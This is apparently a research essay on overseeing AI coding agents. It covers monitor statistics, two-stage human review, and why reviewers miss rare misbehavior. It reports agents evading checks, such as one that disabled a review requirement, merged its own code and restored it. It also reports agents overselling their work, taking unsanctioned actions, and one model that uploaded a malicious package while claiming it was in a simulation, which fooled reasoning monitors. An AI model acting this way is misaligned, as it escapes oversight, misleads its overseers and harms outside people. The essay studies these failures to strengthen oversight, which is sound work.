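The strongest recent result in favor of assistance comes from legal work. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt-collection files met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. People who used an AI assistant that gave its findings with citations were significantly more accurate and faster. They made 62% fewer errors about the balance of the debt, 48% fewer about the debtor's address and 47% fewer about the date of the last payment and the time limit for suing. They also took 24% to 34% less time to check each requirement.

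This task resembles checking an agent's claims against its transcript. The citations probably helped because a reader can verify a cited passage in seconds, and an assistant that pointed to the test output behind each claim might help overseers in the same way. However, the legal files were not written by an AI system trying to mislead the assistant, and citations are less useful when the problem is that something is missing.

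Debate, in which two AI models argue for opposing answers before a judge, has also had some success. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it. Because this compares the judges with their own earlier beliefs, it does not show that debate works better than another source of information. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance.

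*Beyond AI advice* (2026) recommends another approach, which is to withhold the AI's advice from people and combine the two judgments afterward. The potential gain is large. In the data from Shi and colleagues, accuracy would have risen to 78% if the correct answer had been chosen whenever either the unaided people or the model gave it. But nobody knows in advance which of the two is right. The researchers tried 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure and other settings. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the people or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

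## How rarity makes most flags false

In most experiments with overseers, at least half of the cases contained misbehavior, which is usually much rarer in real use. When misbehavior is rarer, a larger share of an overseer's flags are false, even if its hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same, because there are fewer misaligned cases to catch and more acceptable ones to flag by mistake.

### From hit rate to positive predictive value

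The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are truly misaligned. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of misaligned transcripts, flags 5% of acceptable ones, and scores 100,000 transcripts:

| Prevalence | Misaligned transcripts | Hits | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 2% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 4,900 | 25% |
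| 0.1% | 100 | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |

Bayes' rule gives the same results for any prevalence *p*, hit rate *H* and false-alarm rate *F*:

PPV = *pH* / [*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*]

The top of the fraction is the share of all transcripts that are misaligned and flagged. The bottom is the share that the monitor flags, rightly or wrongly. Dividing hits by false alarms gives a version that is easier to do in one's head:

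PPV / (1 − PPV) = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [*H* / *F*]

A flag multiplies the odds that a transcript is misaligned by the likelihood ratio, *H*/*F*. For this monitor the ratio is 16, so even odds become 16 to 1. At 0.1% prevalence, odds of 1 to 999 become 16 to 999, or about 1 to 62. Most of this monitor's flags are false when fewer than 1 transcript in 17 is misaligned.

A monitor with a PPV of 1.6% can still be useful. Someone who reads only flagged transcripts would read about 63 for each misaligned one, compared with about 1,000 for someone who picks transcripts at random. A developer who wants a higher PPV would gain more by reducing false alarms than by raising the hit rate. At 0.1% prevalence, a perfect hit rate would raise the PPV only to 2.0%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise it to 14%. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about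 0.08%.

Rarity also makes the monitor look better at clearing transcripts than it is. At 0.1% prevalence, only about 0.02% of the unflagged transcripts are misaligned, even though the monitor missed 20 of the 100 misaligned ones. That share is so low largely because 99.9% of all transcripts were acceptable to begin with.

### How often agents misbehave in real use

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026), the research group Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 public sessions. It also found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of 4,990 public sessions. Monitor evasion means that an agent weakens or skips a check on its own work without the user's permission. In Transluce's own coding sessions, the rates were 0.1% of 3,627 for severe overselling and 0.0% of 3,671 for severe monitor evasion.

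The judge was Claude Opus 5 with a detailed rubric for each behavior. The team ran the rubrics on 100 random sessions, checked the cases that the judge called severe, and rewrote the rubrics. Then a skeptical verifier, another company's model called GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed each case flagged as severe. It wrote the strongest argument that the behavior was absent, weighed this against the judge's reasoning, and decided whether to overturn the verdict. The team reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubrics again. Because the verifier and the team's hand checks covered only flagged cases, they could reduce false alarms but not misses.

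The rates depend heavily on what counts as misbehavior. Overselling of any severity appeared in 34.7% of the public sessions, about 19 times the rate of severe overselling, and monitor evasion of any severity appeared in 14.7%. A case is severe if the misbehavior was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one severe case, an agent removed the review requirement from a project's main branch, merged its own unreviewed code, which went live automatically, and then restored the requirement. In a case that was not severe, an agent switched off the automatic checks on a commit, but a human still had to review the change before it reached the main branch. The first agent behaved worse, but severity also depends on where the code ends up, so a company with stricter safeguards could have a lower severe rate with the same agent.

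The measured rate also depends on which sessions are sampled. Many coding sessions have no review or monitoring to evade. If half of the public sessions were like this, the rate of severe evasion in the other half would be 3.8%. One user accounted for 41 severe evasion cases, almost half of the total, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules for agents to break. A sample with different users could have given a very different rate, so a confidence interval that treats the sessions as independent would be too narrow.

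AI companies have published much lower rates from their own monitoring. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the safety document for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, lists attempts to circumvent restrictions in under 0.01% of completions and clearly dishonest behavior in under 0.0002%. These rates are not directly comparable with Transluce's, which are per session, because a session can contain many completions. If 0.01% of completions circumvented a restriction and a session contained 200 independent completions, about 2% of sessions would include at least one attempt.

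In March 2026, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI had spent five months monitoring agents used for internal coding, covering tens of millions of trajectories (complete records of an agent's work). About 1,000 conversations, at most about 0.01%, triggered a moderate alert. Many of these came from staff deliberately provoking misbehavior, so the natural rate was lower. No real conversation triggered the highest alert, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming.

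Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of action, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and bypassing a fee or an access token to reach data. It reports that the known cases had minimal real-world impact. According to Park's Korean summary of the review (2026), Anthropic runs each evaluation task hundreds to thousands of times, which helps it catch rare behavior. But calculating a rate from these examples requires the total number of runs searched, not the number of runs per task. Anthropic also found most of the cases in a search that began with cybersecurity tests in July and kept widening, so the number of known cases partly reflects how extensively Anthropic searched.

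Misbehavior can also be common in a particular setting. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%.

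The last column of the next table shows the PPV at each of these prevalence rates for a monitor with an 80% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. A real monitor's hit and false-alarm rates would vary from one behavior to another, but the column holds them fixed to show only the effect of prevalence.

| Source | Behavior | Unit | Rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce, public sessions | Any overselling | Session | 34.7% | 89% |
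| Anthropic on the AISI test | Unsanctioned actions | Run | 21% | 81% |
| Transluce, public sessions | Severe overselling | Session | 1.8% | 23% |
| Transluce, own sessions | Severe overselling | Session | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| *Reckless Agentic Behavior* | Circumventing restrictions | Completion | Under 0.01% | Under 0.2% |
| *Reckless Agentic Behavior* | Clear dishonesty | Completion | Under 0.0002% | Under 0.004% |

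A company can therefore get more true findings for the same effort by concentrating its checks on risky settings, such as runs where an agent has internet access and no safeguards. It would still need some checks elsewhere, since nobody knows all the risky settings in advance.

### Two rounds of review

Companies often have a monitor score every transcript and a person read the flagged ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts are misaligned. The monitor has the same rates as before, and the person catches 80% of misaligned transcripts but also flags 20% of acceptable ones.

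| | Misaligned | Acceptable | Share misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Monitor passes on | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| Person escalates | 64 | 999 | 6.0% |

At five minutes per transcript, the person spends about 420 hours reading, instead of the 8,300 needed to read every transcript. Together, the monitor and the person have a hit rate of 64% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Their combined likelihood ratio is 64, the product of the monitor's 16 and the person's 4.

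About 94% of the escalated transcripts are still acceptable, so whoever receives them should treat an escalation as a reason to investigate, not as proof of misalignment. A third check as accurate as the monitor would leave about 51 misaligned and 50 acceptable transcripts. By then, almost half of the misaligned transcripts would be gone, because each check can only remove transcripts.

The company could miss fewer misaligned transcripts by lowering the monitor's threshold. If the monitor's scores follow the equal-width bell curves of signal detection theory, it could catch 95% of misaligned transcripts at a false-alarm rate of 20%. The person would then escalate 76 misaligned transcripts instead of 64, but would have to read about 20,000 transcripts instead of 5,000 and would escalate about 4,000 acceptable ones.

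### When the monitor and the person make the same mistakes

All of these figures assume that the person's errors are independent of the monitor's. Among misaligned transcripts, and separately among acceptable ones, the person must be equally likely to flag those the monitor flagged and those it didn't. This is often unrealistic, because the person and the monitor are both likely to miss subtle misalignment and to flag strange but harmless commands.

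Suppose the person would miss exactly the same 20 misaligned transcripts as the monitor. The person would then catch all 80 that the monitor flags, so the process would find 80 instead of 64. The higher total is misleading, because neither the person nor the monitor can detect the other 20. If the company also had the person read every unflagged transcript, a person whose errors were independent of the monitor's would find 16 of those 20, but would also raise about 19,000 more false alarms. A person who missed the same 20 as the monitor would find none, and the company might conclude that its monitor misses nothing.

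Shared false alarms are more obviously harmful. If the person escalated all 4,995 acceptable transcripts that the monitor flagged, the PPV would remain at 1.6%. The person's overall false-alarm rate of 20% is high enough for this to happen. Investigators should therefore measure the person's hit and false-alarm rates on transcripts that the monitor has flagged, because these rates determine what a two-stage review finds.

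After Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to review. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, which involved seven runs, and no others as severe. If Claude had wrongly flagged even 0.1% of the 9.2 million, people would have had about 9,200 false alarms to check.

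An earlier search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found only three of the incidents. It left out a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access, and later rounds of review cannot find cases that were missing from the first.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed this incident because they accepted the model's claim. In Anthropic's first report, human analysts also gave too much weight to the models' stated beliefs, and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. Anthropic has since withdrawn that view.

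Giving the second reviewer different evidence may make shared errors less likely. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognize a real system when Anthropic showed them the individual tool outputs from the incident without the preceding context. Similarly, a person who first reads only an agent's actions and their results might notice something missed by a monitor that had read the agent's explanations. However, this approach can miss misbehavior that shows only in the agent's reasoning.

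### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

The share of transcripts that a monitor flags is not the share that are misaligned. If *q* is the flag rate, it includes both hits and false alarms:

*q* = *pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*

Solving for the prevalence gives:

*p* = (*q* − *F*) / (*H* − *F*)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. Suppose a monitor with an 80% hit rate flags 6.5% of transcripts. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, the estimated prevalence is 0.015/0.75, or 2%. If the false-alarm rate is 6%, the estimate drops to 0.005/0.74, or 0.7%. At 7% the estimate is negative, which means at least one assumed rate is wrong or chance has pushed the flag rate down. An error in the hit rate matters much less here. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, changing the hit rate from 80% to 60% raises the estimate only from 2% to 2.7%.

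Few test sets give a false-alarm rate precise enough for estimating prevalence from the flag rate. If a monitor flagged 50 of 1,000 acceptable transcripts, the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate would run from about 3.7% to 6.5%, and the estimated prevalence could be anywhere from 0% to 3.7%. With 10,000 acceptable transcripts, the prevalence range would narrow to about 1.4% to 2.6%. If the true prevalence were 0.1%, even 10,000 would be far too few, because misbehavior would add less than 0.08 percentage points to the flag rate.

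Checking a random sample of the flagged transcripts is usually a more efficient way to estimate prevalence. Prevalence also equals *q* × PPV/*H*, which does not include the false-alarm rate. If careful reviewers checked 400 flags and found about a quarter were right, the estimate would again be about 2%, with a range of roughly 1.7% to 2.3%. Checking 400 flags takes much less work than labeling 10,000 acceptable transcripts. The range leaves out uncertainty about the hit rate, which has to come from a separate test, and the method works only if the reviewers' labels are accurate.

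The same reasoning applies to the 1.8% rate of severe overselling that Transluce measured. If the judge caught 80% of severe cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the other sessions, the true rate would be about 1.0%. If it made no false alarms but caught only half of the severe cases, the true rate would be 3.6%. The judge flagged only 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions as severe, so its false-alarm rate on those sessions cannot have been much above 0.1%, even if every flag was wrong. If that rate was equally low on the public sessions, nearly all of the 1.8% would be real. But the public sessions contained about six times as much mild overselling, so the judge had many more chances to mistake a mild case for a severe one.

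### What zero findings can show

The true rate of misbehavior may be above zero even if an overseer finds none. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent cases contain no misbehavior is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95% limit on *p* is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For large *n*, this gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 3,000 transcripts contain no misbehavior, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%.

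Transluce reports severe monitor evasion in 0.0% of its own 3,671 sessions. That figure is rounded, so there was either one case or none. If there were none, the upper limit on the rate would be 3/3,671, or about 0.08%.

The rule assumes that the overseer would have recognized any misbehavior. With a hit rate of *H*, the limit becomes 3/(*nH*), so an 80% hit rate raises the limit by only a quarter. A hit rate near zero makes even a large search almost worthless. If OpenAI's monitor covered 20 million trajectories without a top-level alert, the upper limit would be about 1 in 7 million for behavior that the monitor always catches. For scheming so well hidden that the monitor catches it only 1% of the time, the limit would be about 1 in 67,000.

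SecurityBrief New Zealand also reports that OpenAI said the monitor flagged every interaction employees had separately reported. That is useful evidence about behavior people can notice, but little evidence about hidden scheming, which employees would probably not have reported. To estimate a hit rate for hidden behavior, testers need cases where they know it occurred.

### Why test sets contain so much misbehavior

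If 0.1% of transcripts are misaligned, a test set drawn at random from real use needs about 50,000 transcripts to contain 50 misaligned ones on average. The actual number could easily be 40 or 60, and a 95% chance of getting at least 50 would require about 62,000 transcripts. One person would need more than 4,000 hours to judge 50,000 transcripts at five minutes each, or 75,000 hours at the 90 minutes that auditors had in the sabotage study by Shenoy and colleagues. Someone would also have to establish whether each transcript was in fact misaligned.

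All that work would still produce an imprecise hit rate. If the overseer caught 40 of the 50 misaligned transcripts, the 95% interval would run from about 66% to 90%. The interval for the false-alarm rate would be only about 0.4 percentage points wide, because that rate would come from nearly 50,000 acceptable transcripts.

An enriched test set, in which misaligned cases are far more common than in real use, avoids this imbalance. The hit rate depends only on the misaligned cases and the false-alarm rate only on the acceptable ones, so investigators can choose how many of each to include. A set of 50 misaligned and 950 acceptable transcripts would measure the hit rate as precisely as the random set of 50,000, with a fiftieth as many transcripts to read. Investigators can then use Bayes' rule to calculate the PPV at the prevalence they expect in real use. They should not report the PPV from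 the enriched set, since it reflects the mix they chose.

A test set that is half misaligned and half acceptable is sensible for comparing AUCs but can be poor for predicting PPV. Suppose an overseer catches 80 of 100 misaligned transcripts and flags 5 of 100 acceptable ones. The confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. At 0.1% prevalence, the PPV could be anywhere from 0.7% to 4.8%, even if the hit rate were exactly 80%. A company would have to check about 140 flags for each misaligned transcript at the low end, and about 21 at the high end. Adding acceptable transcripts would narrow this range much more than adding misaligned ones.

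The calculation also holds only if the overseer's hit and false-alarm rates are the same in real use as on the test set. The rarity of misbehavior does not affect the rates of a monitor that scores each transcript separately against a fixed threshold, though those rates can still change if the real cases are harder. People, however, may flag less when they rarely find anything.

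## Why overseers miss more when misbehavior is rare

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with untrained participants who searched for tools in cluttered pictures that imitated the overlapping shapes in luggage X-rays. Kunar reports that the participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. If it also affects people who review AI transcripts, they will catch a smaller share of misbehavior in real use, where it is rarer, than on a test set where half of the cases are misaligned.

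Wolfe (2016) notes in a later review, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, that false alarms fell as misses rose. When targets became very common, misses fell and false alarms rose. Both results suggest that people change how readily they say "yes". Wolfe also explains that the early studies used novices because radiologists cannot spare the time to read thousands of images for an experiment. At 1% prevalence, even 2,000 images contain only about 20 targets.

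Rarity may also matter for each kind of target separately. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2013) analyzed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players may also have found the rarest items harder to recognize because they were less familiar with them. Still, an overseer who regularly catches false claims about tests could be much worse at catching sabotage, simply because sabotage almost never comes up.

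### Cancers hidden in clinical work

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether the effect also occurs among experts doing their ordinary work. The study used 100 mammograms, 50 with a cancer and 50 without. Some of the mammograms with cancer were the ones on which it had been detected. Others had been taken one or two years before the cancer was detected, and the original readers had called them normal although the cancer was visible in retrospect. The 50 women without cancer had stayed free of it for at least two years.

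Over nine months, the researchers added these cases to the mammograms that 14 radiologists at an urban hospital were reading. This raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each case went to one radiologist. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but the cases carried fictitious names and looked like any others. Only someone who tried to enter a final abnormal report learned that the case was a test. None of the radiologists reported recognizing a test case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory in about three hours.

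| | Clinic | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of cancer | About 1% | 50% |
| Readings of each case | 1 | Up to 6 |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases flagged | 20% | 27% |
| *d′* | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| *c* | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The laboratory rates exclude cases that a radiologist had already read in the clinic. The last two rows are calculated from the published rates. The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. Of the 15 cancers that radiologists missed in the clinic, all six laboratory readers found seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The missed cancers were therefore visible, although six readers together would be expected to find more cancers than one reader does.

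The criterion moved in the expected direction, but the calculated *d′* also differs. If only the threshold had changed, a rise in false alarms from 20% to 27% would have reduced misses to about 23%, not 12%. The clinic's *d′* has a standard error of nearly 0.3, so the difference in *d′* may be due to chance. The 30% miss rate is also imprecise, with an exact 95% interval from 18% to 45%.

Evans and colleagues admit that the two conditions differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that their verdicts would not affect a patient. In the clinic, the researchers could not control who read which case, so they treated the whole practice as one reader. The six radiologists who took part in both phases showed the same pattern, but there were too few readings for a firm conclusion.

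Comparing high and low cancer rates in the same setting would have been hard. If the researchers had added enough cancers to the clinic to reach even 10%, the radiologists would have noticed at once. A laboratory test at 1% would have required each radiologist to read thousands of normal mammograms. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation cannot explain the result, because the radiologists should have tried harder when they thought they were reading for real patients. That is reasonable, but a false alarm also matters less when no patient will be called back, so radiologists might have flagged more mammograms in the laboratory even if cancer had been just as rare there.

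### Why the AUC can stay the same

In 2003, David Gur and colleagues found that prevalence did not change radiologists' AUC in a laboratory. This is compatible with the low-prevalence effect because the AUC depends only on how a reader ranks the cases. It stays the same if the reader rates every case a little lower or requires a higher rating before acting. According to Evans and colleagues, Gur's team reanalyzed the data in 2008 and found that the confidence ratings had changed with prevalence, as expected if the readers' criterion had shifted.

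Other mammography research suggests that AUC is fairly stable. *Impact of prevalence and case distribution in lab based diagnostic imaging studies* reports that prevalence had little effect on AUC in five reader studies with 20 radiologists each. But Egglin and Feinstein found in 1996 that radiologists looking for blood clots in the lungs had different AUCs at 20% and 60% prevalence. On balance, an AUC from an enriched test set is a better guide to real use than a hit rate from the same set, because the hit rate depends on a threshold that may change.

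Comparing *d′* across prevalences can also mislead. *Disease prevalence and the index of detectability* (Kundel, 2000) surveyed 12 studies of lung cancer detection in which prevalence ranged from 0.09% to 48%. The calculated *d′* was 3.9 at low prevalence and 1.4 at high prevalence, which would suggest that readers were better at detecting cancer when it was rare. Kundel attributes the difference to the two bell curves having unequal widths, with a slope of about 0.6. This inflates the usual *d′* at strict thresholds, as it did for Overseer D.

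That explanation probably accounts for only part of the gap. With a slope of 0.6, reducing false alarms from 20% to 1% raises the calculated *d′* by about 0.6, but the surveyed values differed by 2.5. The studies also had different patients, and screening studies can overstate hit rates when some missed cancers are never discovered. For AI oversight, it is safer to compare the same overseers at two prevalences and use ratings to check whether the curves have equal widths.

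### When to flag and when to stop looking

Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010 that rarity changes two thresholds. One is the amount of evidence a person needs before calling something a target, which corresponds to the criterion in signal detection theory. The other, the quitting threshold, determines how long a person searches before deciding there is nothing to find. A reviewer who raises the evidence threshold may see a strange command and decide it is probably harmless, while one who quits early may never scroll down to it.

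These changes can have very different consequences. Suppose a reviewer who reads whole transcripts catches 80% of misaligned ones and flags 20% of acceptable ones. If the reviewer demands more evidence before flagging, so that only about 11% of acceptable transcripts are flagged, the share of misaligned ones caught falls to 67%, while *d′* stays at 1.68.

Now suppose the reviewer keeps the same standard of evidence but reads only half of each transcript. False alarms again fall to about 11%, but hits fall to about 44%, and *d′* drops to 1.1. These figures assume that the misbehavior is equally likely to be in either half and that false alarms arise independently in each. Telling this reviewer to be more suspicious would not help much, because half of each transcript would still be unread. A study of oversight should therefore record how much of each transcript reviewers open and how long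 they spend on it, as well as their verdicts.

Psychologists disagree about how much early quitting contributes. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found that people who were told after each trial whether they were right stopped searching sooner when targets were rare. But for dynamic search, where the display changes as people watch, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes the effect to the evidence threshold instead. Transcripts give people far more opportunity to quit early than a single picture does, so results from pictures may understate how much early quitting contributes to overseers' misses.

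Fatigue is separate from both thresholds. Performance can decline the longer someone works, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Classic vigilance experiments used brief signals that a person could miss if their attention lapsed, whereas a mammogram or a transcript stays on the screen until the reader moves on. In the experiment by Evans and colleagues, the radiologists missed fewer cancers in a three-hour session of 100 cases than in their normal work, so tiredness during the session is unlikely to explain the difference.

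Fatigue and the low-prevalence effect can still occur together. AuntMinnieEurope's *radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions* quotes researchers who treat them as separate and want to measure how performance changes over time at different prevalences. They also warn that a decline during an experiment may only reflect readers getting used to the test set. Investigators could distinguish the two effects by comparing overseers who are at the same point in a shift but have seen different shares of misaligned cases.

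### How large and how certain the shift is

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In each comparison, people searched for a target that appeared in 40% to 60% of trials and for one that appeared in 1% to 30%, mostly 2% to 5%. The researchers expressed each change between the two conditions as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread among individuals.

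| | Average change (*g*) | 95% interval for the average | Range expected in 95% of new studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | −1.80 | −2.14 to −1.46 | −3.50 to −0.10 |
| Discrimination | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 | −0.66 to 0.92 |

The minus sign means the criterion was lower at medium prevalence, so people were more reluctant to report a target when it was rare. A change of 1.80 is very large. If criteria were normally distributed with the same spread in both conditions, the average person at low prevalence would be more reluctant than 96% of people at medium prevalence. Because *g* is not measured in units of *c*, it can't be used to calculate how many more targets people will miss.

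Discrimination (*d′*) did not change reliably on average. However, the results in the last column are consistent with meaningful increases or decreases in particular tasks, so a test of transcript review should still measure *d′* at both prevalences.

People's criterion shifted more when they received feedback after every trial. The effect was 0.97 larger than in studies without feedback, though the interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people learn how rare targets are by being told repeatedly that nothing was there. Summaries at the end of each block had no reliable effect, but all six estimates came from one publication. Many laboratory studies give feedback on every trial, so they may overstate the effect for jobs where people seldom learn whether they were right.

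The shift was not reliably smaller in professional searchers than in novices, and neither the type of image nor the time limit reliably changed it. Expertise in reading transcripts may therefore do little to keep overseers from missing rare misbehavior.

The average shift may be an overestimate. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between studies are a more likely cause. They add that unpublished studies would be unlikely to reverse so large an effect, but this argument supports the effect's direction more than its size. The estimate is also uncertain because they had enough data to analyze fewer than half of the roughly 140 effects that met their criteria.

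The meta-analysis also gives little guidance for very rare misbehavior. The shift grew by about 0.054 for each percentage point between the two prevalences. If that held at every prevalence, a fall from 2% to 0.1% would add only about 0.1 to the shift, even though misbehavior would be 20 times rarer. The Airport Scanner data suggest that detection can fall a great deal in that range. None of the combined comparisons went below 1%, so the linear trend should not be extended below that point.

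### The best threshold depends on costs as well as prevalence

Overseers can be right to be more reluctant to flag something when it is rare. Evans and colleagues give the example that someone who thinks they have seen a flying saucer is usually wise to doubt it. Signal detection theory gives a way to calculate the best threshold, which depends on how bad each kind of error is.

Let *p* be the prevalence and *K* the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. An overseer should flag a case if the odds that it is misaligned, multiplied by *K*, are greater than 1. By Bayes' rule, those odds are *p*/(1 − *p*) multiplied by a likelihood ratio *L*, which is how much more common that level of suspicion is among misaligned cases than among acceptable ones. The overseer should therefore flag when:

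*L* > (1 − *p*) / (*pK*)

With two bell curves of equal width, the natural logarithm of *L* is *d′* multiplied by the distance from the midpoint between the curves. Setting *L* equal to the right-hand side and solving for that distance gives the best criterion:

*c* = ln[(1 − *p*) / (*pK*)] / *d′*

Here are the results for Overseer A, whose *d′* is 1.68:

| Prevalence | Hits, equal costs | False alarms, equal costs | Hits, miss costs 49 times as much | False alarms, miss costs 49 times as much |
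|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 99.9% | 93% |
| 10% | 32% | 1.6% | 97% | 57% |
| 2% | 7% | 0.08% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | less than 0.001% | 17% | 0.4% |

When 2% of transcripts are misaligned and misses and false alarms count as equally bad, the ideal overseer catches only 7% of the misaligned cases. In 10,000 transcripts, it makes 186 misses and about 8 false alarms, or 194 errors in total. Approving everything would produce 200 errors, so an overseer with this *d′* barely helps if the only goal is to minimize errors.

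If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, this exactly offsets the rarity of misaligned cases, and the best criterion is zero. The overseer then makes 40 misses and 1,960 false alarms, which together are as bad as 3,920 false alarms. Keeping the strict threshold would raise that total to about 9,100. An overseer who rarely flags may therefore be acting rationally, but on the wrong weighting of misses and false alarms. This could easily happen if a company praises reviewers for accuracy, or if reviewers deal with complaints about false alarms but never see the harm from a miss.

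By the same calculation, the mammography radiologists' threshold in the clinic, at 1% prevalence, would be ideal if missing a cancer were about 80 times as bad as flagging a healthy patient. Their threshold in the laboratory would be ideal if a miss were only about 1.7 times as bad. If a miss were 80 times as bad in the laboratory too, an ideal reader would have flagged nearly everything there. Either the radiologists moved their threshold much less than the change in prevalence alone would justify, or they cared less about misses when no patients were involved. These ratios are rough because they come from imprecise rates and assume equal bell curves, but they show that a higher miss rate in the clinic does not prove that the clinical threshold was wrong.

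Quitting early can be rational in the same way. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a person checking AI drafts that each contain at most one important error. In its example, finding an error takes five minutes of checking on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it counts as losing 600 minutes. The best checking time is then about 18 minutes if 30% of drafts contain an error, 4 minutes if 2% do, and zero if fewer than 0.85% do.

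At those times, the checker finds 97%, 58% and none of the errors. If an escaped error led to a loss of 6,000 minutes instead, the best checker would find 96% of the errors even at a 2% error rate. A company that considers a missed case of sabotage disastrous cannot assume that reviewers on an ordinary schedule will take that harm into account.

Some experiments suggest that people take stakes into account. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that rewards diminish the low-prevalence effect. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013), Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues had ten radiologists and ten novices look for three kinds of lung lesion. A harmless kind appeared in 40% of images, a potentially serious one in 8%, and cancer in 2%. The radiologists missed 4.3% of the harmless lesions but only 1.5% of the cancers. The novices' miss rates did not differ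 significantly between the three kinds.

The radiologists' knowledge of which lesions matter may have protected them, but the test was unusually favorable. The two kinds of lesion were easy to tell apart by color, and half of all images contained one, so lesions in general were common. Radiologists also often ignore the harmless kind at work. The result shows that experts can prioritize a rare and serious target, but not that they would stay alert if 98% of the images had no lesions.

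Overseers may know the right threshold and still fail to keep to it. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, the mammography researchers argue that people have little voluntary control over the tendency to miss rare targets and cannot overcome it by reminding themselves that the search is important. Instructions can shift thresholds in other tasks, so a company might see more flags on the day it asks for more caution, but the change may not last through weeks of acceptable transcripts.

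### When people widen the category instead

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In separate tasks, David Levari and colleagues (2018) asked people to sort colored dots that ranged from purple to blue and written research proposals that ranged from ethical to unethical. When blue dots became rare, people began to call some purple dots blue. When unethical proposals became rare, people began to reject proposals they had previously accepted. The researchers called this prevalence-induced concept change.

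In signal detection terms, the low-prevalence effect raises the criterion and concept change lowers it. Which one occurs appears to depend on feedback. Lyu and colleagues (2021), as described by Caruso and colleagues, gave people similar sorting tasks. Without feedback, people expanded the rare category, and with feedback, they became more reluctant to use it. A person who keeps finding nothing may suspect that they are overlooking something, unless feedback shows that there was nothing to find.

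Cox tested whether this also applies to visual search. Participants looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 80% of trials in some blocks and 20% in others. The 106 people who received feedback after each trial missed more Ts when they were rare. The 98 who received no feedback showed no reliable change in misses, but they raised more false alarms at 20%, as concept change would predict. Targets are rarer than 20% in most screening, and some participants in other studies have shown the usual low-prevalence effect without feedback.

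More realistic tasks have produced weaker evidence for concept change. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments with road hazards and cancerous blood cells in which the low-prevalence effect disappeared without feedback, but people did not become reliably more willing to report a target. The blood-cell study included experts as well as novices. In a study of skin lesions, the category widened slightly without feedback. Withholding feedback may therefore prevent a rise in misses without causing many more false alarms, at least for targets with a fairly definite appearance.

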